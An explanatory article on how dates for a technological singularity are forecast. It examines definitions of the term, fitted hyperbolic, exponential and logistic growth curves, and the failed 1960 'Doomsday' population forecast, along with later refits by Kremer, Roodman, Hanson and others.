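# Forecasting the date of a technological singularity: conjecture, fitted models and standards of evidence

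## What does a forecast of the singularity's date claim?

A technological singularity is a hypothesised transition after which technological change is too fast or too deep for earlier patterns to hold. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, traced the idea to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), to conversations between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam in the 1950s, and to I. J. Good's 1965 account of an "intelligence explosion"; the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge gave it its present name in 1993. Some people have since predicted the year it will happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose 2045, according to the reference page on the term on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Such dates come from arguments, expert judgement, simulations and curves fitted to measurements. Writers disagree about whether a date deserves any trust if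 it hasn't been fitted to data, and about whether fitting is enough to justify trust.

Much of the public argument about the singularity offers no date, or none that anyone could check. Pedersen complained in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) that in San Francisco one person says it is coming, the next says it is hype, and "nobody has a number". In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that humanity is "now, like, in the singularity". *What is the AI singularity?* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cautioned that the remark did not confirm that OpenAI had built a system that could endlessly improve itself. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The claim was still unverified when Common Dreams published *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race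 Grow*. On 22 November Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity. *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (El Cronista, 2026) noted that he named no model and gave no specific evidence.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Musk that fully self-driving cars still do not exist, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. LeCun's example is at least observable, but he and Musk had not agreed to use it as the test. NDTV noted in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) that there is no universally agreed threshold for superintelligence.

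### One word, nine meanings

A forecast of the singularity's date can be unclear partly because the word "singularity" has several meanings. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg lists nine from the literature and finds three main groupings among them.

In the first grouping, accelerating change, the singularity is a period of exponential or faster technological growth that brings economic and social change with it. Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 belongs to this grouping. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), described the strong version of this view, in which technology follows smooth curves, so a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when it will cross a key threshold.

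In the second grouping, the prediction horizon, rapid change or the arrival of minds more capable than human ones makes the future impossible to predict from what people know now. A date in this sense is the point where forecasting stops working.

An intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence makes up the third. Smarter systems improve themselves, and the improved systems do so again. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. (Sandberg lists the explosion and the emergence of superintelligence as separate meanings, since the second could happen without the first.)

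The other meanings are less common in forecasts of AI. Self-improving technology is the general idea that better tools speed up the making of still better ones. A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organisation, such as artificial intelligences succeeding humanity. In a complexity disaster, growing interconnection raises both the benefits and the instability of a system until it reaches a crisis. The inflexion point is when growth along an S-shaped curve starts to slow. The singularity in this sense may already have happened. Sandberg cites a fit by D. J. LePoire to the history of physics that puts the midpoint at 1925. The ninth meaning is infinite progress in a finite time, which Sandberg says few if any people find plausible.

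These differences matter for dates because, as Yudkowsky argued, the strong forms of the three main views contradict each other. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to make a prediction for 2099. That person assumes that the future stays predictable after such machines exist, contrary to the prediction-horizon view, and that the machines will not speed up the trend, contrary to the intelligence-explosion view.

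Even one grouping can contain several events. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by software improvements alone, one that also needs AI-driven advances in chip design, and one that needs AI-driven chip production as well. Software improvements have the shortest delays and chip production the longest, so the three could arrive years apart. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) similarly separated imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent economic transformation in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He observed that each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with one about speed and scale, so a reader can accept the direction but reject the date.

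In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus discussed several such milestones, with dates far apart. He put the computing capacity of the human brain at about a billion billion operations a second and projected that the fastest supercomputer would reach that speed by 2017. He reported estimates that computers would reach human-level intelligence in 10 to 100 years. His economic milestone was output growth of more than 20% a year, which would double the size of an economy in under four years. One of his extrapolations placed this around 2100.

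A machine could outdo every human researcher without the economy growing by 20% a year, and the reverse is also possible. Nordhaus argued that fast progress in computing does not necessarily raise economic growth, because production also takes labour, energy and natural resources. If firms and consumers cannot easily substitute information for these things, better computing eventually stops affecting the growth rate. A machine could then make discoveries faster than any laboratory while the economy grew at its usual pace. A forecast date for such a machine is therefore a date for 20% growth only if a further argument about substitution supports it. Fast growth could also come without a superhuman researcher. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines only have to replace human workers, not outdo the best researchers. Because factories can build these machines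 on demand, whereas people have to grow up, annual growth rises at least tenfold and the economy doubles in months.

### Event, quantity and rule

A dated forecast that other people can check has three parts: an event, a measurable quantity, and a rule for what value of the quantity counts as the event or as a reliable sign of it.

Nordhaus's forecast of 2100 has all of them. The event is growth above 20% a year. The quantity is capital's share of national income, roughly the part not paid to workers. The rule comes from a simulation in which growth passes 20% at about the point where capital's share passes 80%. Nordhaus then fitted a trend to American data, which showed the share rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and extended it to 80%. This gave 2100, plus or minus 20 years depending on the period he used for the trend.

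Nordhaus himself called this kind of projection primitive, and its weak part is the 80% rule. The trend comes from data, but the rule comes from a simulation in which he assumed that capital improves by 10% a year and that information capital substitutes fairly easily for labour (an elasticity of 1.25, where anything above 1 allows growth to accelerate). The date therefore depends on whether substitution is that easy, which is the main question of his paper and can't be determined from the trend.

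A conjecture usually names the event but leaves out the quantity and the rule. Hanson made this objection to Vinge in a 1998 mailing-list discussion. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors behind it, brains or computers, get faster. But he could not tell which measure of progress Vinge meant, and he thought Vinge needed to support his timing by stating how rapidly progress increases with processor speed. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, restated his position that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. This describes the event more clearly, but still not in terms that an observer could measure.

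A fit has the opposite gap, because it starts from a quantity but the forecaster often assumes the rule. The 1960 fit to world population and Pedersen's fit to a count of AI papers both use real data, but nobody expects infinitely many people or papers, so the forecaster has to connect the end of the curve to the event of interest. The quantity is then a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one wants to forecast. Fits to historical trend data also presuppose that the singularity grows out of a large process already under way. Sandberg judged that they probably cannot support or refute claims about a singularity in the sense of an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

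### From bare conjecture to fitted curve

Forecasts therefore vary in how much they specify. Bare conjectures specify the least. In a November 2026 post that Common Dreams reported, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". He gave reasons for concern and conveyed urgency, but gave no measurement that would show him to be wrong. In a reasoned judgement, the forecaster specifies more by describing a mechanism, weighing evidence for and against it, and stating a date or a probability that others can later score.

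In a simulation, the forecaster writes the mechanism as equations, chooses the inputs and runs the equations forward. Sandberg summarises an early model of this sort by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. In it, spending on AI enlarges the effective community of human and machine computer scientists, which shortens the time computing power per dollar takes to double. Time is counted from when machines reach near-human ability. With an initial doubling time of four years, the formula goes to infinity in under five years at one level of spending, in about eleven years at a tenth of that level, and in more than twenty-one at a hundredth. The equations show precisely how the result follows from the inputs, but not which level of spending is right.

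The fitted curve is at the far end, where measured data set the numbers in the formula. Many forecasts fall between these positions. Nordhaus, for example, took his trend from data and his threshold from a simulation. A forecast's place in this order is also a poor guide to its quality. Gerald Hawkins's equation for the dates of fundamental shifts in human thought converges on 2053, but Sandberg noted that it rests on only five data points. Sandberg also warned that people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try fitting curves that contain one.

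### Four growth curves and how to fit them

Most of these forecasts use one of four curves. In the table below, each curve starts at 100 and initially grows at a rate of 10 a year. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 122 | 125 | 121 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 200 | 157 |
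| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 | 210 |
| 9.9 | 199 | 269 | 10,000 | 222 |
| 20 | 300 | 739 | no meaningful value | 331 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time stays constant (here just under seven years) and it never becomes infinite at a finite date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. In the table, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third a year and a quarter. The total time approaches ten years as the doublings continue, so the formula reaches infinity in year 10, the date called the pole. Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

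The exponential and the hyperbola differ in how strongly a quantity's present size drives its further growth. Sandberg writes growth as X′ = gX^φ, where X is the quantity, X′ is the amount it gains per unit of time, g is a constant and φ sets the strength of this feedback. Growth is exponential when φ is 1, and the curve has a pole when φ is even slightly above 1. The hyperbola in the table has φ equal to 2, so when the quantity doubles, its yearly gain quadruples.

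Only the hyperbola has a pole from which a forecaster can read a date. With a line or an exponential, the forecaster must choose a threshold and find the year in which the curve crosses it. The curve need not accelerate to do so. In a case Sandberg describes, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level, attracts little notice, and then passes quickly through the narrow human range. With a logistic curve, the forecaster can use a threshold or the inflexion point at half the ceiling, which in the table falls a little after year 8.

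Fitting a curve means choosing the numbers in its formula so that it passes as close as possible to the observations. The usual method, least squares, finds the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the observations and the curve. Squaring stops gaps above and below the curve from cancelling out, and it makes one large gap count for more than several small ones with the same total.

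Suppose the observations are 100 in year 0, 123 in year 2 and 160 in year 5. For the curves in the table, the total is 109 for the line, 26 for the exponential, 13 for the logistic curve and 1,604 for the hyperbola. But a fit may adjust the hyperbola's pole, and moving it from year 10 to year 13, with the start still at 100, cuts the total to about 30. The hyperbola then fits nearly as well as the exponential, which has no pole.

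## How does a fitted curve produce a date, and what happened to the 1960 forecast?

The best-known date derived from a hyperbola's pole is Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite at about that time. The paper was about population, not technology, but it is useful for judging singularity forecasts because some of them use the same kind of curve and its date has now passed.

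### How feedback produces a pole

The calculation starts from growth per head, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. If this rate stays constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that the rate falls as fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply, because the flies compete for food, and this gives a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed that humans differ because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster per head.

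They wrote growth per head as a₀N^(1/k), where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. The population's yearly gain, dN/dt, is growth per head multiplied by the number of heads:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k) × N = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

In the simplest case, k is 1 and growth per head is proportional to the population, as in the hyperbola tabulated earlier. The date is easiest to see by following 1/N instead of N. By the calculus rule for reciprocals, 1/N changes at a rate of −(dN/dt)/N², which here is −a₀N²/N², or −a₀. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite.

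Other values of k work the same way, except that the quantity falling in a straight line is N^(−1/k), which loses a₀/k a year. If t₀ is the date when it reaches zero, then

N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t), and so N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K stands for (k/a₀)^k. The date t₀ is the pole.

Feedback much weaker than in the simplest case also leads to a pole. Suppose the yearly gain rises as N to the power 1.01, barely above proportionality. Each doubling then takes about 0.7% less time than the last, and infinitely many of them take about 145 times as long as the first. Any power above 1 gives a finite total in the same way, provided the feedback never weakens. (Growth can exceed proportionality by less than any power, for instance as N times the logarithm of N, and then it has no pole.)

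### Fitting the formula to world population

The authors found 24 estimates of world population in the literature, ranging from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They removed figures that seemed merely to repeat other figures, so as not to count the same evidence twice, and they left 1958 out of the calculation. Least squares then gave three numbers:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
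- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the formula is nearly the same as dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. In 1958 there were 68.87 years left. Raising 68.87 to the power 0.990 gives 66.0, and dividing 179 billion by 66.0 gives 2.7 billion people.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
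| 1958 | 2.7 | just under 3 |
| 1976 | 3.7 | about 4 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | about 5.5 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 |

The recorded figures are partly inferred from neighbouring years. Grunge's *Why 2026 Will Be The End Of World, According To This Scientist* (2024) gives 3 billion for 1960. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz described the population as just passing 4 billion in a paper he wrote in September 1976 (Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) has it falling behind from about 1993, so the two curves evidently crossed around then. The 2023 figure is the World Bank's.

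According to the paper's equation for growth intervals, a population grows by a factor of p in (1 − p^(−1/k)) times the time left before the forecast date. With k at 0.990, a doubling takes 0.503, or about half, of the time left, so the forecast had to go wrong quickly. (The paper prints 0.445 instead of 0.503, which does not follow from its own equation. With that coefficient, the doubling from 1958 would end in about 1989, when the formula gives 4.9 billion people instead of the required 5.4 billion.) Starting from 1958, the formula has doublings ending in about 1993, 2010, 2018 and 2023. The population completed the first doubling roughly on time but still hasn't completed the second.

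The close match in 1993 also hid a slowdown. On the table's rounded figures, the world's population grew by about 1.5 billion between 1976 and 1993, while the formula predicted growth of 1.8 billion. The totals still nearly matched in 1993 because the actual population had been above the curve in 1976. In 1976 the formula predicted a doubling in about 25 years, but the actual doubling, from 4 billion to 8 billion, took about 46. Anyone comparing growth rates instead of totals would have had reason to doubt the date well before 1993.

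### Could Charlemagne have predicted the date?

Von Foerster and colleagues also defended their date by arguing that earlier observers would have reached nearly the same one. They wrote that, with their equation and the population figures available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that by 1960 the error had fallen to about 10 years. The paper does not show the calculations behind these figures.

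Much of this apparent gain in accuracy comes from the date getting closer. Charlemagne, in about 800, was some 1,230 years from the date, so an error of 300 years is about a quarter of the remaining time. The share is also about a quarter for Elizabeth, in about 1600, then 13% for Napoleon and 15% for the authors. With k near 1, the time left is roughly K divided by the population, so the same percentage error in a population figure produces a smaller error in years as the date approaches.

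The thought experiment also supplies the rulers with an equation chosen using data up to the 1950s, when they would have had to find one from the data of their own time. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, fitted the earlier period separately. He found that the population figures from 10,000 BCE to 1700 follow a curve whose pole lies in the year 3130. His curve has a slightly different form, and he used modern reconstructions of past populations, so this does not exactly repeat the 1960 exercise. An adviser to Elizabeth I using such a curve would have forecast a date about eleven centuries later than 2027.

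Even if the estimates had converged, they would not have shown that anything would happen on the date. On a hyperbola, the time left equals k divided by current growth per head. With k at 0.99, a population growing by 1.44% a year, the formula's rate for 1958, has 0.99/0.0144, or about 69 years, left. The date therefore only restates the current growth rate. Successive estimates will agree as long as growth follows the hyperbola, even if it is about to stop doing so. Similarly, passengers in a car heading for a wall at constant speed can time successive stretches of road and agree ever more closely on the moment of impact, but their agreement is no evidence about whether the driver will brake. Successive fits also aren't independent, since each one reuses most of the data behind the one before.

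Similarly, the margin of ±5.50 years measures only how well the data fix the date if the formula is right. It doesn't account for the chance that the formula is wrong. Even if the formula is right, changing the exponent can offset a change in the date. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, notes that a pole near 2100 with k at 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

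A forecast can be tested only if it gives values in advance that could turn out to be wrong. The 1960 formula gave such values for world population. Its figure of 5.5 billion for 1993 was accurate, but its figure of 26.6 billion for 2020 was far too high. This showed that growth had stopped following the curve, well before the date at which the curve becomes infinite.

### From the first letters to 13 November 2026

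Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) criticised the forecast in *Doomsday*, an exchange of letters with its three authors in *Science*. The three published a further reply in 1962, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". For decades, population figures supported the forecast. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 article by James Serrin, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and Umpleby's own from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

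According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), the demographers' main objection was that the doubling time cannot shrink indefinitely, because pregnancy alone takes about nine months. This limit rules out an infinite population but does little to explain why the forecast failed. The formula's doubling time drops below nine months only in 2025, when it predicts about 120 billion people, whereas the real population diverged from the curve at under 6 billion.

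Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, gives a better explanation in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. The rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality, especially among children. Once few children died, further falls in mortality could not keep speeding up growth. People also came to want fewer children, and those surveyed almost everywhere now say they want about two. Fertility also has a biological limit. The formula requires growth of about 3% a year in 1993 and 14% in 2020. Growth of 14% would require at least one birth a year for every seven people alive, even if nobody died.

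The 1960 paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for controlling population, modelled on the thermostat. It calculated that the mechanism would have to cut the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or slightly more than two children per family. IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Ediev comments that humans evidently had the peoplo-stat built in already.

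The paper supports both the reading that the forecast failed and the reading that people escaped it. According to its subtitle, the number of people will become infinite if growth continues as it did over the previous two thousand years. Falling birth rates can't refute this claim because it is conditional, but for the same reason it doesn't forecast an event. Elsewhere the authors went further. They claimed they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population growth for at least three more generations. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". This was wrong as a forecast of population size.

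Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke, picking a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday, according to a *New York Times* report that Kosmo cites. The fit gave 2026.87, which falls in mid-November, but with an uncertainty of five and a half years in each direction, any day from 2021 to 2032 would have been about as defensible. As Tiroler Tageszeitung recounts, *Time* magazine explained soon after publication that he wanted a striking way to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate ends in catastrophe. He did not expect an infinite population. The serious claims were that population growth speeds up as the population gets larger, that it had done so for two thousand years, and that only deliberate control would stop it. Ediev partly agrees, accepting that larger populations may well have produced more knowledge, which improved survival and allowed further growth. The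 economist Michael Kremer later built a growth model on this idea. But Ediev dates the formula's exceptionally good match to the period from 1600 to the mid-twentieth century, which is much shorter than two thousand years.

About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026. On 12 and 13 November, researchers met in Vienna for the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, which Yakovenko organised. They discussed whether warnings of catastrophe can help to prevent it. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports their examples of acid rain and the ozone layer, where dire forecasts led governments to act. Such forecasts can fail because people heed them. That defence is harder to make for the 1960 paper, since Ediev's explanation rests on child mortality and the number of children people want, and both could change without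 a warning about 2026.

In a recent essay in *Science*, Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued that the 1960 forecast's mathematics was sound but that it mistook a temporary demographic change for a universal law. He gave the same warning about forecasts of depopulation that assume today's low birth rates will continue, and about forecasts for technology and AI, where current rates of progress may be real but won't necessarily lead to endless acceleration.

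### Yakovenko's refit and what a cause adds

If the growth was temporary, it should have a starting date and a cause, and Yakovenko tried to find both using population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found roughly exponential growth until 3000 BCE, at a rate that multiplied the population by 2.7 every 2,800 years. Growth then gradually became faster than exponential. In about 1693 the data shift to a much steeper curve, on which the population gains people about four times as fast. When he plotted 1/N against time, the points after 1800 fell close to a straight line that reaches zero in 2030. This pole is almost the same as the one in the 1960 forecast, but it is based on three centuries of data rather than the whole of history.

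Yakovenko attributes the change in 1693 to the Industrial Revolution and the heavy use of fossil fuels. As evidence, he cites the linear rise of atmospheric carbon dioxide with population from 1700 to 2000, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. He explains this with two equations that together produce a pole. In the first, population grows at a rate proportional to humanity's technical and material achievements. In the second, these achievements grow at a rate proportional to population. For the period after 1700, he measures achievement by excess carbon dioxide, so that fuel allows more people to live and more people extract more fuel.

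The straight line is weaker support for this than it may appear, because it would look the same if population had grown for other reasons and each additional person had burned a similar amount of fuel. The relation also breaks down after 2000, when population growth slowed while carbon dioxide kept rising. Under Yakovenko's equations, more fuel should have produced faster growth per head. He acknowledges that these equations do not describe how the approach to the pole ends, and he adds a separate one for that.

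The additional equation replaces the pole with a peak. Yakovenko borrowed its form from quantum physics, where two curves approach each other and then veer apart. It predicts that world population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. He justifies a limit by arguing that the time scale of growth has shrunk to about 64 years, roughly a human lifetime, and cannot shrink much further. The data up to 2023 bend away from the straight line, as the equation requires. But they contain no decline in world population, so the steep fall after 2030 comes from the symmetry of the chosen curve. The United Nations expects a peak in the 2080s, at about 10.3 billion according to Kosmo.

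The new forecast may already be failing. The estimate of 8.3 billion for November 2026 is above Yakovenko's maximum, more than three years before 2030. This is not yet decisive, because the estimate exceeds the maximum by only about 1%, and he fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly below the United Nations' figures. He also wrote that a delay of a decade or two would not alter his main findings. That allowance may be reasonable for a theory of human history, but it makes the 2030 date much harder to test.

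Knowing the cause of growth can improve a forecast if it indicates when the curve should stop applying. Fitting alone cannot identify the cause, because very different mechanisms lead to the same equation. Yakovenko notes that other researchers had derived his faster-than-exponential curve from the idea that a larger population raises the Earth's capacity to support people, and even from a model of speculative bubbles in which money and asset prices drive each other up. These mechanisms would fit the population data equally well until growth slowed, but they differ in what an observer should watch for next. Under von Foerster's account of cooperation, growth should have kept accelerating as communication improved. Under Ediev's account, an observer should watch child mortality, which cannot fall below zero, a limit that was already visible in 1960.

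## Why do fits to long-run history give different dates?

World population left the 1960 curve because people had fewer children, which alone does not show that invention or production slowed. Other researchers have fitted economic output, alone or with population, and their poles lie decades apart, partly because they fit different quantities. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) fits a simple hyperbola to each series, using historical estimates by the economist Angus Maddison. The reciprocal of the quantity is a − kt, where t is the year, so the quantity becomes infinite at the pole, in the year a/k. For population, the constants are 8.724 and 0.004267, which give a pole in about 2045. For output, they are 0.01716 and 0.000008671, which give 1979. Together, the curves imply infinite output in 1979 with a population of about 3.6 billion. Output began to depart from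 its curve around 1950, and population around 1963.

### How strongly size drives growth

In 1993 Michael Kremer gave the population hyperbola an economic explanation, which Sandberg sets out in equations. Output is proportional to (AL)^(1−α), where A is technology, L is population and α lies between 0 and 1. Income per head stays at subsistence, so any extra output turns into extra people. Technology grows at the rate bL, because more people have more ideas and each new idea builds on old ones. If output per head is constant, L^α must rise in step with A^(1−α), so population grows (1−α)/α times as fast as technology:

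L′/L = b × (1−α)/α × L

Growth per head is therefore proportional to population. This is the simplest case of the 1960 formula, and it has a pole.

Kremer then tested the idea on population estimates reaching back a million years. According to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Kremer compared the growth rate between successive estimates with population size, and estimated the power B to which size is raised. For the figures up to 1960, B was 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112, about two standard errors above the 1 that the simple model requires.

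A difference of that size matters for a date because, as with the 1960 curve, the years left before the pole equal 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). With that rate and a B of 1.22, the pole comes 39 years later, in 2007. Raising B by two standard errors moves the pole to 2001, and lowering it by two moves the pole to 2016.

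Models with much the same account of ideas can also give no date. The demographer Ronald Lee, whose 1988 model Kremer adapted, made the growth rates of population and technology depend on the logarithms of their levels. Both can then grow faster and faster yet remain finite at every date. Kremer reworked the model so that people reinvest output in population growth, and the new equations again reach infinity at a finite date. According to Sandberg, Sergey Kapitza kept growth proportional to the square of population but added a limit on how fast humans can reproduce. His model gives the year 2000 as the point where growth starts to slow, rather than when population becomes infinite.

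### Adding chance

Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His preferred series runs from 10,000 BCE, when he puts it at $1.6 billion (four million people at $400 each, roughly subsistence), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. Informally, his equation is

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + ε

where Y is gross world product, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, δ is a constant rate of loss or gain, and ε is a random shock at every moment. A shock has lasting effects in this model. A plague that cuts output also cuts the growth that the output would have supported, so it can delay everything that follows.

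The fitted value of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. To see how much chance matters, Roodman ran the fitted equation forward from 10,000 BCE many times. In a sample of twenty runs, output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE in one and has still not done so by 5000 CE in others. The median date over all runs is 1527 CE. When the runs start from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% confidence range for that median of 16 years either side. In the fitted model, the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69.

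Like the margin on the 1960 date, the 16-year range shows only how precisely the data determine the median if the equation is right. It does not show how far random shocks could move the explosion from the median. The probability of 1 in 10^69 also assumes that the equation is right.

The date also depends on faster growth than the world economy had in 2019. If B is 0.55 and 28 years remain, the rule used above for Kremer requires growth of about 6.5% a year. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. At that rate, the same rule puts the pole 49 years away, in about 2068. This arithmetic is rough because it ignores the shocks. The model gives the earlier date because it starts from the level of output in 2019 but takes the growth rate from the curve fitted to all of history. This amounts to assuming that the economy will soon return to that curve.

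Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, because delays such as the time people take to adopt inventions would prevent it, although output could still become enormous. He reads the pole as a sign that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable. In a simulation with separate stocks of technology, capital, people and skills, he started all except population at 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in another. He chose the first value so that the economy would explode around 1800. With the second, about 0.3% lower, the economy never escaped poverty. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output rose steeply and then collapsed. The feedback behind his 2047 date is therefore also compatible with collapse or continued poverty.

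### Waves and steps

In a fit to a smooth hyperbola, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small departures from one long trend. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001) included such departures in their formula. Sandberg reports that they fitted population, output and financial data with powers of T − t, the time left before a critical date T, and allowed the exponent to be a complex number. The real part of the exponent produces faster-than-exponential growth, and the imaginary part adds waves that become more frequent as T approaches, a pattern also seen in physics, for instance in materials about to break. They interpreted T as the irreversible end of the present era. In their view, a new technology of the familiar kind could not prevent it, because innovation helps drive the curve towards T.

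Robin Hanson removed the smooth acceleration altogether. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world output since two million BCE, in 54 data points, as a few separate exponentials. A fast-growing activity can exist for a long time while it is too small to affect the total, and then overtake the old economy. Hanson's preferred version has three such modes:

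| Mode | Doubling time | When it becomes the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

He combined each pair of modes as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x and y are their sizes and a is fitted to the data. A large value of a makes the change from one mode to the next abrupt, and a small value makes it gradual. For farming a is 2.4, which is consistent with farming having competed with hunting for the same land. For industry it is 0.094, which suggests that industry and farming helped each other.

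This version has an average error of 1.7%. A plain sum of four exponentials has an error of 1.8%, while the best hyperbola has an error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. Hanson's two models of growth modes therefore fit better, but they are also more flexible, with eight adjustable numbers each compared with three for a hyperbola.

An exponential has no pole, so Hanson dated the next mode by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones. If output grows by a similar factor in each era, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, judging by hunting and farming. If each mode goes through a similar number of its own doublings, the dates are 2067 and 2075. He also used the growth of animal brains over the past 550 million years, which gives 2072 on the first assumption and 2120 on the second. Each of the three changes of mode in his table, counting the one from brain growth to hunting,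 shortened the doubling time by a factor of roughly 150 to 240. Another such change would leave the economy doubling every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson called this estimate remarkably precise, but it rests on only three past changes, one of which compares brain size with economic output.

Hanson checked his models by refitting them to the data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only a 22-fold increase, because it put the industrial transition in 2060. Since 2000, however, the preferred version has overestimated growth. Its growth rate halfway through a transition is the average of the old and new rates, which implies that the world economy should have been doubling every twelve and a half years around 2020. The doubling that ended in 2019 took about 19 years.

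Hanson also became more cautious about the conclusion. In May 2000 he wrote that the economy "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a later wording, "could see". In the December 2000 abstract, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

### Lists of milestones

Some forecasters list turning points, such as the first tools or the scientific revolution, and measure the gaps between them. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, infinitely many turning points fit into a finite time, and the forecasters take the date on which they converge as the pole.

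Gerald Hawkins's equation for the dates of "mindsteps", fundamental changes in human thought, starts at the year −30,629 and adds 98,048 × (1/4 + 1/4² + 1/4³ + …), one term for each step, so each gap is a quarter of the last. The steps fall in about 6117 BCE, 11 CE, 1543 and 1926, with the next two predicted for late 2021 and 2045. The series adds up to one third, which gives a limit of 2053.

The limit depends heavily on the fraction. If each gap is a quarter of the one before, the time left after 1926 is a third of the last gap of 383 years. If each gap were a third of the one before, the time left would be half of 383 years, and the limit would move to about 2117. If each were half, the limit would be about 2309. Hawkins had five data points to fit an equation with three adjustable numbers, which left very little to test it with.

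Other lists of events give different dates. Roodman describes one that François Meyer published in 1947, with upswings in human development at 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 0.4 times the last. If the gaps kept shrinking by that ratio, the upswings would converge on about 2180. Sandberg cites an analysis by Laurent Nottale and colleagues of the main economic crises of Western civilisation, which gives about 2080. He also cites Robert Aunger, who found that the gaps between major transitions had shrunk over the long run but had levelled off in the last century, and took this as evidence against a singularity.

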